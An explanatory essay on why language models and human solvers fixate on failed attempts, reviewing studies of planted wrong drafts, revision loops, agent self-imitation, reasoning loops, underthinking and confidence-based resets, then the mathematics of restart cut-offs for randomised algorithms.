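Strong models are easier to mislead when they can do less reasoning. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 2,048 tokens of chain of thought. The researchers put a wrong answer into the context, either as the user's guess or as the model's own earlier reply, and did not ask the model to check it. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% after the user's guess and 37% after the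 model's own earlier replies.

Asking a model to check the draft can itself lower its score. When Cheng and colleagues dropped that request, GPT-OSS-20B solved 41.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with one wrong draft, compared with 17.5% when it had to check. The draft alone therefore lowered this model's score by about 11 points, and the request to check lowered it by another 24. The researchers suggest that checking makes the response longer, which can itself reduce accuracy. But on science questions, Nemotron-32B's score fell from 49.4% to 39.4% without the request. The steepest drop in the table is therefore a poor measure of the effect of a wrong draft alone, though many systems that ask a model to improve its own work do pair the draft with a request to check it.

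### Mistakes or mere length

A draft also makes the context longer, and models tend to do worse with long contexts whatever is in them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes with a simple task. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number. On every turn it reads a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They scored each new step by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake did not count twice.

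Even when the record was completely correct, models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy on the same turn was lower still when the record contained more wrong totals, so the contents of the context matter as well as its length. Larger models were no less affected by these errors.

Reasoning models, however, showed no such effect. This seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, though the tasks may explain the difference. A reasoning model can work out each small sum from scratch, so it barely needs the earlier totals. But a failed solution to a competition problem contains a method that the model may well adopt.

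### What the new attempt takes from the old one

To find out whether models copy the structure of a failed attempt, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and has to combine them into 24, using each number once with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and the failed draft is (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4, which makes 32. The expression can be drawn as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the numbers at the ends of the branches:

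```
        ×
       / \
      +   4
     / \
    7   ÷
       / \
      8   8
```

The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where a change means relabelling, deleting or inserting a single node. One correct answer, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, is at distance 1 from the draft because the only change is from + to −. Another, 7 × 8 − 8 × 4, is at distance 5 because the solver has to relabel the top node, delete the + and the ÷, and insert two multiplications.

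Across the models, answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than clean-slate answers were. The gap remained when the researchers removed the prompt's permission to reuse sound ideas from the draft, so that permission alone doesn't explain the similarity. An answer close to the draft can still be correct, as the nearest one in the example is. But the gap shows that the draft influences how a model builds its next solution and doesn't merely distract it.

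Language models show a cruder kind of copying on multiple-choice questions. Nam and colleagues planted a randomly chosen wrong option in the context as the model's own earlier answer and repeated it up to ten times. Each question had four options, so a model that went wrong for unrelated reasons would choose the planted option in about a third of its wrong answers. After ten repetitions, the seven small models in this test chose it in 75% to 99% of their wrong answers.

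### Why a warning is not enough

Telling a model that the draft is wrong can help a good deal, but not in every case, which suggests that failing to notice the error isn't the whole problem. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to describe the draft as incorrect several times, in capital letters, and to tell the model not to copy its final answer. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B rose from 67.5% to 76.9%, compared with 83.8% with no draft. On the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to its 78.3% with no draft. But on AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 43.8% to 25.0%.

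General knowledge was the only task on which most models did better with a labelled draft than with none. Those questions are multiple-choice, so the label may have helped by ruling out an option.

On a long mathematical problem, labeling a draft as wrong gives the model much less information, because the label rules out only one of many possible final answers and doesn't identify the step that went wrong. The draft also stays in the context.

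The researchers then looked only at responses in which the model had declared the draft incorrect. This selection favours the model because it excludes every response in which the model missed the error. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% in these responses, higher than when it started without a draft. For that model, the harm seems to come mainly from drafts whose errors it misses. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5%, so it often recognised that the draft was wrong and still failed to reach the right answer.

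An agent can also return to an idea it has already rejected. In one case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents took over another agent's search for a particular school, working from condensed versions of its record. One agent ruled out a candidate in its second action and returned to it twenty actions later. Every condensed version also kept the first agent's assumption that the school was in a gold-rush town, although the question did not mention one.

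### Why repeated revision can make answers worse

Many systems try to improve an answer by repeatedly showing it to the model and asking for a better one. When Cheng and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy fell from round to round. When they instead had the model solve the problem several times without seeing its earlier attempts and took the most common answer, a method called majority voting, accuracy rose steadily as they added attempts.

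A short calculation shows how revision can make things worse. Let pₜ be the share of answers that are right after t rounds. Let a be the chance that the model answers correctly after reading a right draft, and b the chance after reading a wrong one. Then

pₜ₊₁ = a · pₜ + b · (1 − pₜ).

On the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B starts at p₀ = 0.52, with a = 0.73 and b = 0.175. In the first revision, the model changes 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects only 17.5% of its wrong answers. With the same a, it would have to correct about 29% of its wrong answers to stay at 0.52. The formula gives 0.46 after one revision and 0.43 after two, and the values settle at b / (1 − a + b), or about 0.39. These predictions are rough because the formula treats all problems as equally hard.

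Voting avoids this problem because the model makes each attempt without seeing the others. Wrong answers to a mathematical problem often differ from one another, so the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. Revision loses this advantage because the model tends to repeat mistakes from the previous attempt.

### Cleaning the draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to clean the draft before the model used it. In the better of two versions, the model wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, used the plan to pick out the draft's useful and correct steps, and then solved the problem with only those steps in its context.

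Cleaning the draft brought GPT-OSS-20B to 53.1% on AIME 2024. The fair comparison is with the 41.3% it scored when given an uncleaned draft and not asked to check it, because the cleaning method also leaves out the request to check. Cleaning therefore adds about 12 points. However, the method takes three calls to the model, and its score is only slightly above that of a single call with no draft.

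In other cases, cleaning the draft recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Qwen3-32B scored 62.9% on the code task with a cleaned draft, compared with 54.0% with the uncleaned draft and 75.8% with no draft. The best evidence for cleaning comes from Nemotron-32B, which scored 92.0% on HMMT 2025 with a cleaned draft and 80.4% with none. A failed attempt can evidently help, at least if the model is good enough to find the useful parts.

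### Training a model to start over

The second remedy is to train the model to drop a bad draft. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of 80,000 examples, half with right drafts and half with wrong ones. Each example with a wrong draft contained a check that found the error, followed by a solution the model had written from scratch. In the examples with a right draft, the check confirmed the draft and the model reused its answer.

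| GPT-OSS-20B, % correct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft, before training | 51.9 | 51.9 | 40.2 | 58.6 |
| Wrong draft, before training | 17.5 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Wrong draft, after training | 40.6 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Right draft, before training | 73.1 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| Right draft, after training | 50.6 | 49.0 | 44.9 | 49.1 |

Training recovered two thirds of the loss on AIME 2024 but much less on the other three sets. It also lowered scores by 22 to 28 points when the draft was right. On three of the four sets, the trained model did about as well with a right draft as the original model did with no draft, which suggests that it learned to disregard drafts in general. If half the drafts were right, the trained model would score the same as the original on AIME 2024 and about 10 points lower on the other three sets.

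Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only for correct final answers, raised its accuracy with wrong drafts by 2 to 5 points. Nam and colleagues had more success using reinforcement learning to train small models on prompts with planted mistakes. Accuracy with bad contexts was 43% to 60% higher than after training without the mistakes. But the models did not reliably get better at correcting their own failures over several turns, perhaps because those failures tend to occur on problems the models can't solve anyway.

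### Agents that imitate themselves

An agent's context fills with its own actions, and the agent may start copying them even when none is a mistake. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied this in eight simulated environments, including a maze, a household and a shopping site. Qwen3-8B, running without a chain of thought, averaged 54.4 points when it could read its whole history and 64.9 when it could read only the last six rounds. In the maze, the scores were 39 and 74, although the full history contained everything the agent had learned about the maze and so should have helped.

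The researchers think the cause is a normally useful skill. A language model that reads a few worked examples will continue in the same manner, which lets people teach it a new task inside a prompt. An agent's past replies look like worked examples even when they are bad, so the agent tends to repeat them. Wan and colleagues call this tendency conversational inertia.

Their evidence comes partly from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each earlier token when it computes the next one. When a model was writing the twentieth token of a reply, for example, it gave extra weight to tokens near the twentieth place in its earlier replies. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a grid of attention weights. As the history grew, the model's own replies received a growing share of the total weight, while the share for messages from the environment stayed about the same. Copying would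 produce these patterns, but they don't show that copying causes the failures. Agents often write every reply in the same format, which would also produce the diagonal lines.

Wan and colleagues tested a remedy called clipping, in which the harness lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then cuts it back to the latest one. Compared with always showing the last six rounds, clipping raised Qwen3-8B's score from 64.9 to 68.9 and GPT-4o-mini's from 66.0 to 71.1, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 58.6 to 59.2. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds gave Qwen3-8B a score of 68.8, no better than clipping alone, so most of the benefit appears to come from the deletion.

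They also trained the two open-weight models to be less influenced by their own history. At each point in a task, the model proposed one action after reading a long history and another after reading a short one. Training made the short-history action more likely, without anyone having to judge which action was better. Together with clipping, this brought Qwen3-8B to 72.5 and Llama to 59.8. It also reduced the diagonal attention by more than 10%.

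Clipping discards information, and sometimes the agent needs it. In the household environment, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with its full history and 54.5 with clipping.

### How close this is to human fixation

A language model given a failed draft can declare it wrong and then write a solution that resembles it. Bilalić and colleagues observed similar behavior in chess players, who said they were looking for a shorter win while their eyes stayed on the squares of the familiar one. Both models and players do better when the first idea is absent from the start.

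In an early direct test for Luchins's effect, *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) gave two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o two kinds of sums. Sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ? have a shortcut because the same number appears on both sides, while sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? have none. If solving six sums without a shortcut creates a mental set, the solver should then miss the shortcut when one becomes available. When the models reasoned step by step, they took three steps whichever kind came first, and their accuracy on the shortcut sums stayed the same or rose after they had done the other kind.

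Models used more steps when asked to reason step by step. Haq and colleagues interpreted this as a mental set, but it isn't evidence of one, because the prompt asked for those steps. With only six problems in each condition, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Nam and colleagues came closer to Luchins's result by showing models a correct but unusual solution. One programming problem asked whether a rearranged three-letter string could be put right with at most one swap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved it by counting the letters that were out of place, while the example listed the answer for all six arrangements. When the example appeared five times as the model's own earlier reply, Claude wrote the same program in all 50 attempts. It did the same on two of the other four problems. Without the examples, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for these three problems. With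 the examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro still wrote at least 38 different programs for each problem. Any change in the text counted as a new program, so the count measures copying better than it measures variety of method.

One difference is that Luchins's volunteers became attached to a rule that had worked for them, whereas a model can pick up a random error that it would have been unlikely to make itself. Cheng and colleagues compare the model's error to anchoring, in which a number that people have just heard pulls their estimate towards it, even after they learn that the number is worthless. None of these studies gave people the drafts that the models saw, so they can't show whether people would have been misled less.

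Song (2026) argues in *Cross-Context Review* that a fresh start works differently for models than for people. In Song's account, a new session helps by removing the earlier conversation, which had anchored the model's judgement. Song considers it a category error to call this incubation, because a model does not rest or think between sessions.

Song tested this on reviewing work rather than solving problems. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then looked for errors under four conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its error reports that were right.

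| What the reviewing model could read | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 27.1% |
| The finished piece and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole earlier conversation and a first review, for a second review | 21.7% |

Song first reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song corrected this in a later version after excluding one set of results whose origin could not be confirmed. Only the advantage over a second review in the same session remained. Even that comparison is unclear, because the model reviewed in Korean in the old session and in English in the new one.

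The best reply to Song is that incubation doesn't require rest or unconscious thought. If breaks help people because a wrong idea fades, a new session removes the idea more thoroughly. Song's experiment can't rule this out. Song argues that if incubation were the cause, a delay within the same session should help, and cites the second review, which didn't help. But that review followed the first without any delay, and an idle pause would have changed nothing anyway. For a model, the closest equivalent to a person's break is a stretch of unrelated text.

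Kwon (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Reclaim Evaluation*. In one problem, the model has to find the total cost of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The correct answer is $46, but a note gives the cost of the pens as $27. The model accepts this false figure and builds on it for several turns. Kwon then tells it that something above is wrong and asks it to recheck. The model recovered in 4 of 24 trials when this message came immediately after those turns. It recovered in 12 of 24 when the longest stretch of unrelated text came in between, although the mistake was still in its context.

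So a model may be more likely to recover from a mistake after some unrelated text, even if the mistake stays in the context. The evidence is slight because it comes from eight problems, each run three times on one small model. When Kwon varied how long the model had built on the mistake, recoveries went from 10 to 5 to 14 to 1 out of 24, which suggests a lot of noise. A precise correction helped more than unrelated text. When Kwon told the model that the pens were the problem, it recovered in 15 of 24 trials without any unrelated text.

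## Telling a failing line of reasoning from a slow one

In the experiments on wrong drafts, the researchers knew which drafts were wrong, but a solver in the middle of a problem usually doesn't know whether a line of reasoning is wrong. One that has produced nothing for an hour may be hopeless, or it may need more time.

A solver can err by persisting in a bad line of reasoning or by abandoning a good one. Persisting wastes time or computation and can deepen fixation, but the solver keeps getting evidence that something is wrong. Abandoning a good line wastes the work already done and may lose the answer, and the solver may never learn that the dropped idea would have worked. Saving the old work makes this second error less harmful, because the solver can go back to it.

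With a fixed time limit, a solver doesn't have to judge whether a line of reasoning is failing or just slow, but the limit cuts off both kinds. To do better, the solver needs a sign that appears often in failing attempts and rarely in attempts that would have succeeded.

### The feeling of getting closer

The most obvious sign is the solver's own sense of progress. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked students to mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a scale from cold to hot. Some of the problems were school algebra, and others, including the cheap necklace, were insight problems, which mostly depend on a single new idea. In the minute before a correct answer, the ratings rose gradually on algebra but hardly at all on the insight problems.

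In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people rated how close they felt to the solution on a ten-point scale. On 78% of the puzzles they solved, the rating rose by no more than one point before they found the answer. When they gave a wrong answer, the rating tended to climb more steadily. On puzzles like these, a growing feeling of closeness was, if anything, a bad sign. People may have gradually convinced themselves to accept an answer that seemed good enough.

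Metcalfe and Wiebe also asked students to rank five problems, before working on them, by how likely they were to solve each in four minutes. They compared the rankings with the results using a measure called gamma, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. Gamma was 0.40 for algebra problems and 0.08 for insight problems, which is too close to 0 to show that students could predict which insight problems they would solve. The students were also overconfident, giving themselves an average 59% chance of solving the insight problems but solving 34%.

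The success rate of the whole group predicted a student's results much better than the student's own predictions did, with a gamma of 0.60 for algebra and 0.77 for insight problems. Someone who has watched other people try a problem may therefore judge a solver's chances better than the solver can. The puzzles had a time limit of a few minutes, and not every later experiment found the same difference in warmth. Still, the results give little reason to drop an approach just because it feels cold, at least on a problem that needs a new idea.

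### Progress that hides a dead end

Countable progress is also sometimes misleading. In the nine-dot problem, the solver has to cross out nine dots in a three-by-three square by drawing four straight lines without lifting the pen. The lines have to extend beyond the square, and usually fewer than 5% of people find the solution within ten minutes.

In 2001, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed that people judge each line against a target that changes as they go. Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Modelling insight*, give it as

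target = dots remaining / lines remaining.

Suppose a solver draws along the edge of the square, starting at a corner.

| Line | Dots remaining before it | Lines remaining | Target | New dots crossed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first three lines all meet the target, and the attempt fails only on the last. In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) argue that this is why the puzzle is hard. People find many satisfactory ways to draw three lines, so they don't consider moves that gain less at first but lead to a solution.

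If this is right, people should do better when a bad approach fails sooner. In two of the 2001 experiments, the researchers drew the first line for the solver. A line that stayed inside the square led to more solutions than one that ran outside it, even though the outside line showed solvers that they could leave the square, which people usually miss. According to the theory, this happens because the inside line makes the solver fall short of the target earlier.

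In *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution of an insight problem*, Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022) tested the same prediction by allowing only three lines. After an ordinary first line through three dots, each of the other two has to cross out three more, so the usual approach fails almost at once. Of the 69 people who began with this version, 24 solved it, compared with 9 of the 67 who began with four lines, even though the three-line solution sounds harder because it needs long lines that meet at sharp angles. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may have another cause, since three lines may lead people to see three rows of dots instead of a square.

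A measure of progress can also help if it happens to point towards the solution. Ormerod and MacGregor asked people to correct false equations, written in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, by moving one match. In the hardest kind, the answer has two equals signs. Only 4 of 32 people solved a version with small numbers, but 21 of 34 solved one in which one large numeral caused most of the imbalance and contained the match to move.

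The practical difficulty is choosing how to measure progress. On Knuth's even case, Claude worked on a faster search, but this brought it no closer to a general construction. A solver gets more useful information by first testing the part most likely to fail than by counting finished steps.

### Stopping to look

A solver who never stops to check will miss even a clear sign of failure. *Learning to think mathematically* (Schoenfeld, 1992) presents timelines of how people divide their time between activities such as reading, exploring, planning and checking. In a typical attempt, students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it until they ran out of time. A mathematician working on a difficult problem switched between activities and often paused to assess how the work was going. The mathematician also had plenty of bad ideas, but dropped them sooner than the students did.

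Mathematicians also know more mathematics than students, so the contrast can't show that the pauses alone made the difference. Schoenfeld tried to teach the pauses directly by asking students, while they worked, what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how the result would help. A student who can't answer the last question has a reason to reconsider the approach, even if the solution feels close.

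People may also have some sense of when they need a break. *The effect of interruptions and breaks on insight and impasses* (2008) describes an experiment in which one group worked on insight problems continuously, a second had to switch tasks at set moments, and a third could switch whenever they liked. The third group solved more problems and reached fewer impasses than the second. The second group reached fewer impasses than the first but did not solve more problems.

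This is consistent with Metcalfe and Wiebe's results, because someone can notice that they have run out of ideas without knowing how far away the solution is. But the advantage of chosen breaks could have other causes. An imposed interruption sometimes cuts off a line of reasoning that is going well, and people may work better when they control their own time.

### When a model repeats itself

A program can detect some signs of impasse in a language model without analyzing the problem. The simplest is repeated text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They tested open-weight reasoning models on AIME problems at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

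All the models looped at low temperatures, small ones more than large ones. In one family, the version with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and the version with 32 billion in 37%. They also looped more on hard problems. At temperature zero, another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest.

Pipis and colleagues trace loops to imperfect learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to an earlier point 30% of the time. A model that had learned this perfectly and always chose the likeliest option would move forward. But the correct step differs from problem to problem. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps applies, it divides the 70% among them and gives each 14%. Going back still has 30%, so the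 model goes back every time. In general, if going back has probability p and the model confuses n possible steps, it goes back whenever

p > (1 − p) / n.

The loop then strengthens itself, because each repetition makes the model more confident that the next text will be the same.

A solver caught in a loop is stuck, but its line of reasoning is not always wrong. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B began sensibly on a problem about pairing letters, then started repeating a fact about how the pairs are sorted. QwQ-32B, a larger model whose outputs the smaller model was trained on, continued from the text up to the final loop and made substantial progress.

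In another example, the line of reasoning was wrong. The small model was counting the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and restarted its analysis, then repeated the mistake and the contradiction several times. It had correctly detected the failure, but its earlier attempts were still in its context when it restarted.

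Raising the temperature removes most loops, but the models still reason less efficiently than their teacher, so a lack of repetition is weak evidence that a line of reasoning is going well. A model can also wander without repeating itself, or settle into a thinking trap, which is an early wrong commitment that later checking fails to undo. Researchers have trained a separate detector for these traps. An agent may also repeat actions while working normally, such as running the same test after every change to a program, but one that gets the same error from the same command ten times is probably stuck.

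### Low confidence and missing evidence

An agent's final response can also contain a sign of failure. *DR-DCI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a search agent built on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The agent gathers documents from a large collection into a working folder, searches the folder with ordinary command-line tools, and gives an answer with a confidence score. It answered 591 of 830 difficult research questions correctly (71.20%).

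| Final response | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 70 or less, and the agent reported that it lacked evidence or could not answer | 49 | 0 |
| Confidence of 70 or less, without such a report | 127 | 27 (21%) |
| All others | 654 | 564 (86%) |

For the 49 questions in the first row, the researchers deleted the conversation but kept the folder, and a new agent tried to answer from the documents in it. It got 17 right, which raised the total to 608 correct answers, or 73.25%. The folders held on average 52% of the documents that contained the answer, so in some cases the first agent had gathered the evidence and failed to use it. The 49 resets cost $4.44, or about nine cents each, compared with about four cents for an average first attempt.

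None of the 49 responses was correct, but this is nearly true by definition, because an agent that declines to answer gives no answer that could be right. The rule is safe for the same reason, since a reset cannot discard a correct answer. However, the rule misses 190 of the 239 wrong responses.

Lu and colleagues did not reset the 127 questions in the second row, because 27 of the answers were already right and a new attempt might replace them with wrong ones. In a pilot analysis, indiscriminate resets did turn some correct answers into wrong ones, though the researchers don't report how many. Resetting may still have been worth the risk. If it had corrected the other 100 answers at the same rate as before, it would have gained about 35 correct answers and lost at most 27. But the rate could well be lower for these questions, because an agent that has settled on a wrong answer may have filled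 its folder with documents about that answer, which the next agent would inherit.

A stricter confidence threshold would be a compromise. Only 3 of the 93 responses with a confidence of 50 or less were correct, so resetting all of them would put few right answers at risk. Lu and colleagues did not test this. They also did not compare the reset with a second attempt that started from an empty folder, so some of the 17 recoveries may be due to the extra attempt.

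### Leaving a good idea too soon

All these signs are meant to stop a solver from persisting too long, but reasoning models may also have the opposite problem of dropping promising ideas before working them out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They divided chains of thought into separate "thoughts" wherever the model changed its approach, often with a word such as "alternatively". On AIME 2024, wrong responses were on average more than three times as long as right ones and contained over five times as many switches.

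The count of switches alone proves little, because models also switch more on hard problems, where they fail more often anyway. So Wang and colleagues had two other models judge whether each thought could lead to the correct answer. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one thought that a judge considered correct. To measure how much work followed the first such thought, they defined an underthinking score for N wrong responses:

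score = (1/N) · Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ).

Here Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is its length up to the end of the first correct thought. If no thought is correct, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the response adds nothing to the score. In one example, the first of 25 thoughts was on the right track and ended at token 411 of 7,681, which gives 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95.

The judging is a weak point. In a check on 55 thoughts that had ended in wrong answers, the judges called about 18% correct, even though they could see the correct answer. If such errors are independent, the judges have a roughly 70% chance (1 − 0.82⁶) of approving at least one of six bad thoughts. Many wrong responses contain more than six thoughts, so judging errors alone could produce much of the reported 70% figure.

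The remedy provides better evidence because it changes the switching directly. A model scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Without retraining the models, Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of words that signal a switch, throughout the first 600 tokens of each thought. This cuts the odds of choosing those words by a factor of about 20.

| Model and test | % correct, normal | % correct, with penalty |
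|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate science questions | 57.6 | 59.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 |

Accuracy rose in every row, though most of the gains are small and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The results suggest that these models sometimes switched too early. They don't support a general rule against switching, since the penalty applied only near the start of each thought and a model could still switch later.

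When a prompt asked DeepSeek-R1 to finish its ideas, the model scored 72.4%, slightly below its normal result. But the prompt also told it to keep its responses brief, so this was a poor test of whether instructions can make a model persist. Some engineers tell agents to keep working for hours, which may keep them from giving up but doesn't stop them from jumping between half-finished ideas.

The later paper *SmartSwitch* (2025) draws the same distinction, treating switching as a useful way out of unproductive ideas and frequent, hasty switching as the problem. It also reports more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers. Both studies used early reasoning models, so their figures are weak evidence of how often current models make this error.

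Underthinking and fixation can occur in the same response. A model may drop a good idea at the first difficulty and then keep returning to a bad one. An observer therefore can't judge from the number of switches whether the model is persisting too long or not long enough. The reason for each switch is more informative. A contradiction or a failed test is a reason to leave an idea, while a messy calculation may only mean that the work is slow.

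### A checklist

For a person:

- Test the part most likely to fail first. People did better on the nine-dot problem when the usual approach failed early.
- Don't rely on feeling warm or cold when the problem needs a new idea. Find out how other people have fared with it, since group results predicted success better than students' own forecasts.
- Pause regularly to ask how the current step will help. Schoenfeld's students often never did.
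- Take a break when ideas run out, not at a set time. Self-chosen breaks led to more solutions than imposed ones.

For an agent and its harness:

- Stop the run when a long passage, or the same action with the same result, keeps coming back. Save the work and let another model continue it, as QwQ-32B did successfully.
- If a restart ends in the same contradiction, remove the earlier attempts from the context before trying again. The model that kept them repeated its mistake.
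- Reset when the agent reports that it can't answer. This recovered 17 of 49 questions in Lu and colleagues' test and put no correct answers at risk.
- When the agent gives an answer with low confidence, keep that answer while a new attempt runs. In the same test, 27 of 127 such answers were right.
- Before the agent changes its approach, have it state what ruled out the old one. Discouraging early switches raised accuracy for all three models that Wang and colleagues tested.

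## How long to try before restarting

Sometimes a solver sees no sign of failure, such as repeated text or a failed test, and knows only how long the attempt has been running. Computer scientists have studied this situation in Las Vegas algorithms, which are randomised programs that always give a correct answer but take an unpredictable time. The theory starts from the distribution of solving times, meaning how likely an attempt is to finish within one minute, two minutes, and so on.

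Suppose an attempt at some problem takes 10 minutes with probability 0.3 and 1,000 minutes otherwise. Without restarts, the expected time is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 703 minutes.

Now suppose the solver abandons every attempt after 10 minutes and begins again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, so the solver needs 1/0.3 attempts on average, which take about 33 minutes. Restarting helps even though the solver is no more skilled than before, because an attempt that has run for 11 minutes still needs another 989, while starting over takes about 33 on average. In general, restarting saves time when the current attempt is expected to take longer to finish than starting over would.

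### Choosing a cut-off

Let q(t) be the chance that an attempt has finished by minute t. If the solver restarts after every t minutes, the expected total time is

(t − Σ q(s)) / q(t),

where the sum runs over the whole minutes s below t. The top line is the average length of one attempt. It would be t if no attempt ever finished early, but the solver saves a minute for each s at which the attempt is already done, and q(s) is the chance of that. The bottom line accounts for failures: if an attempt succeeds with probability q(t), the solver needs 1/q(t) of them on average. For the example above, the formula gives these results.

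| Cut-off t (minutes) | Average length of one attempt | Chance of success, q(t) | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | Never finishes |
| 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 33 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.3 | 57 |
| 100 | 73 | 0.3 | 243 |
| 1,000 | 703 | 1 | 703 |

In this example, no attempt succeeds if the cut-off is one minute too short, while a cut-off twice as long as necessary adds 24 minutes to the average time. If each new attempt needs some preparation, such as reading a program's files, that time is added to the numerator. Five minutes of preparation would raise the best average time from 33 minutes to 50.

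Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman showed in 1993 that a fixed cut-off is the best possible plan when the distribution of running times is known, as *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) recounts.

### Heavy tails

Restarts help most when solving times have a heavy tail. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one in which the chance of still being unfinished falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of needing more than t minutes is 1/t. Half of all attempts take more than 2 minutes, one in a hundred takes more than 100, and the average is infinite. The longer an attempt has run, the longer it is likely to continue. After 100 minutes it has an even chance of running for at least another 100, and after 1,000 minutes, for at least another 1,000.

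Such tails arise in backtracking search, in which a program fills in one value at a time and undoes its latest choices when it meets a contradiction. If one of the first choices was wrong, the program may have to try everything that could follow from it before it returns to that choice. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) describes this as a positive chance of entering a part of the search that takes exponentially longer than the parts seen so far. A restart lets the program make a new first choice without finishing that part.

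With a fixed cut-off t, the chance that a problem is still unsolved after m attempts is (1 − q(t))ᵐ, which falls exponentially as m grows. In the ten-minute example, 2.8% of problems remain unsolved after 100 minutes with restarts, compared with 70% without them. Most leading SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, now use restarts.

According to *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*, researchers first thought the running times were long because many of the problems were exceptionally hard. Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and Nuno Crato then ran randomised programs repeatedly on a single typical problem and found a heavy tail there too, so the same problem could be quick on one run and very slow on the next.

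Restarting helps only if the time needed varies between attempts at the same problem. Suppose instead that 30% of problems always take 10 minutes and the other 70% always take 1,000. A log of first attempts on many problems would look the same as if every attempt had a 30% chance of taking 10 minutes and a 70% chance of taking 1,000, but a solver who restarted every 10 minutes would never solve the slow problems. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to attempt the same problem more than once.

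### When restarting is useless or harmful

If an attempt has the same chance of succeeding in every minute, restarting makes no difference. With a chance of 1 in 100 per minute, the expected time is 100 minutes whatever the cut-off, because an old attempt is no closer to success than a new one.

Restarting does harm when the chance of success rises with the time already spent. Suppose an attempt is equally likely to finish in any minute from the 1st to the 60th. Without restarts, it takes 30.5 minutes on average. Restarting every 30 minutes raises the average to 45.5, because the solver abandons attempts that were certain to finish within the next half hour. Work that builds on itself tends to follow this pattern. For example, an agent that spends an hour learning how a large program works is much more likely to fix the bug in its second hour than in its first.

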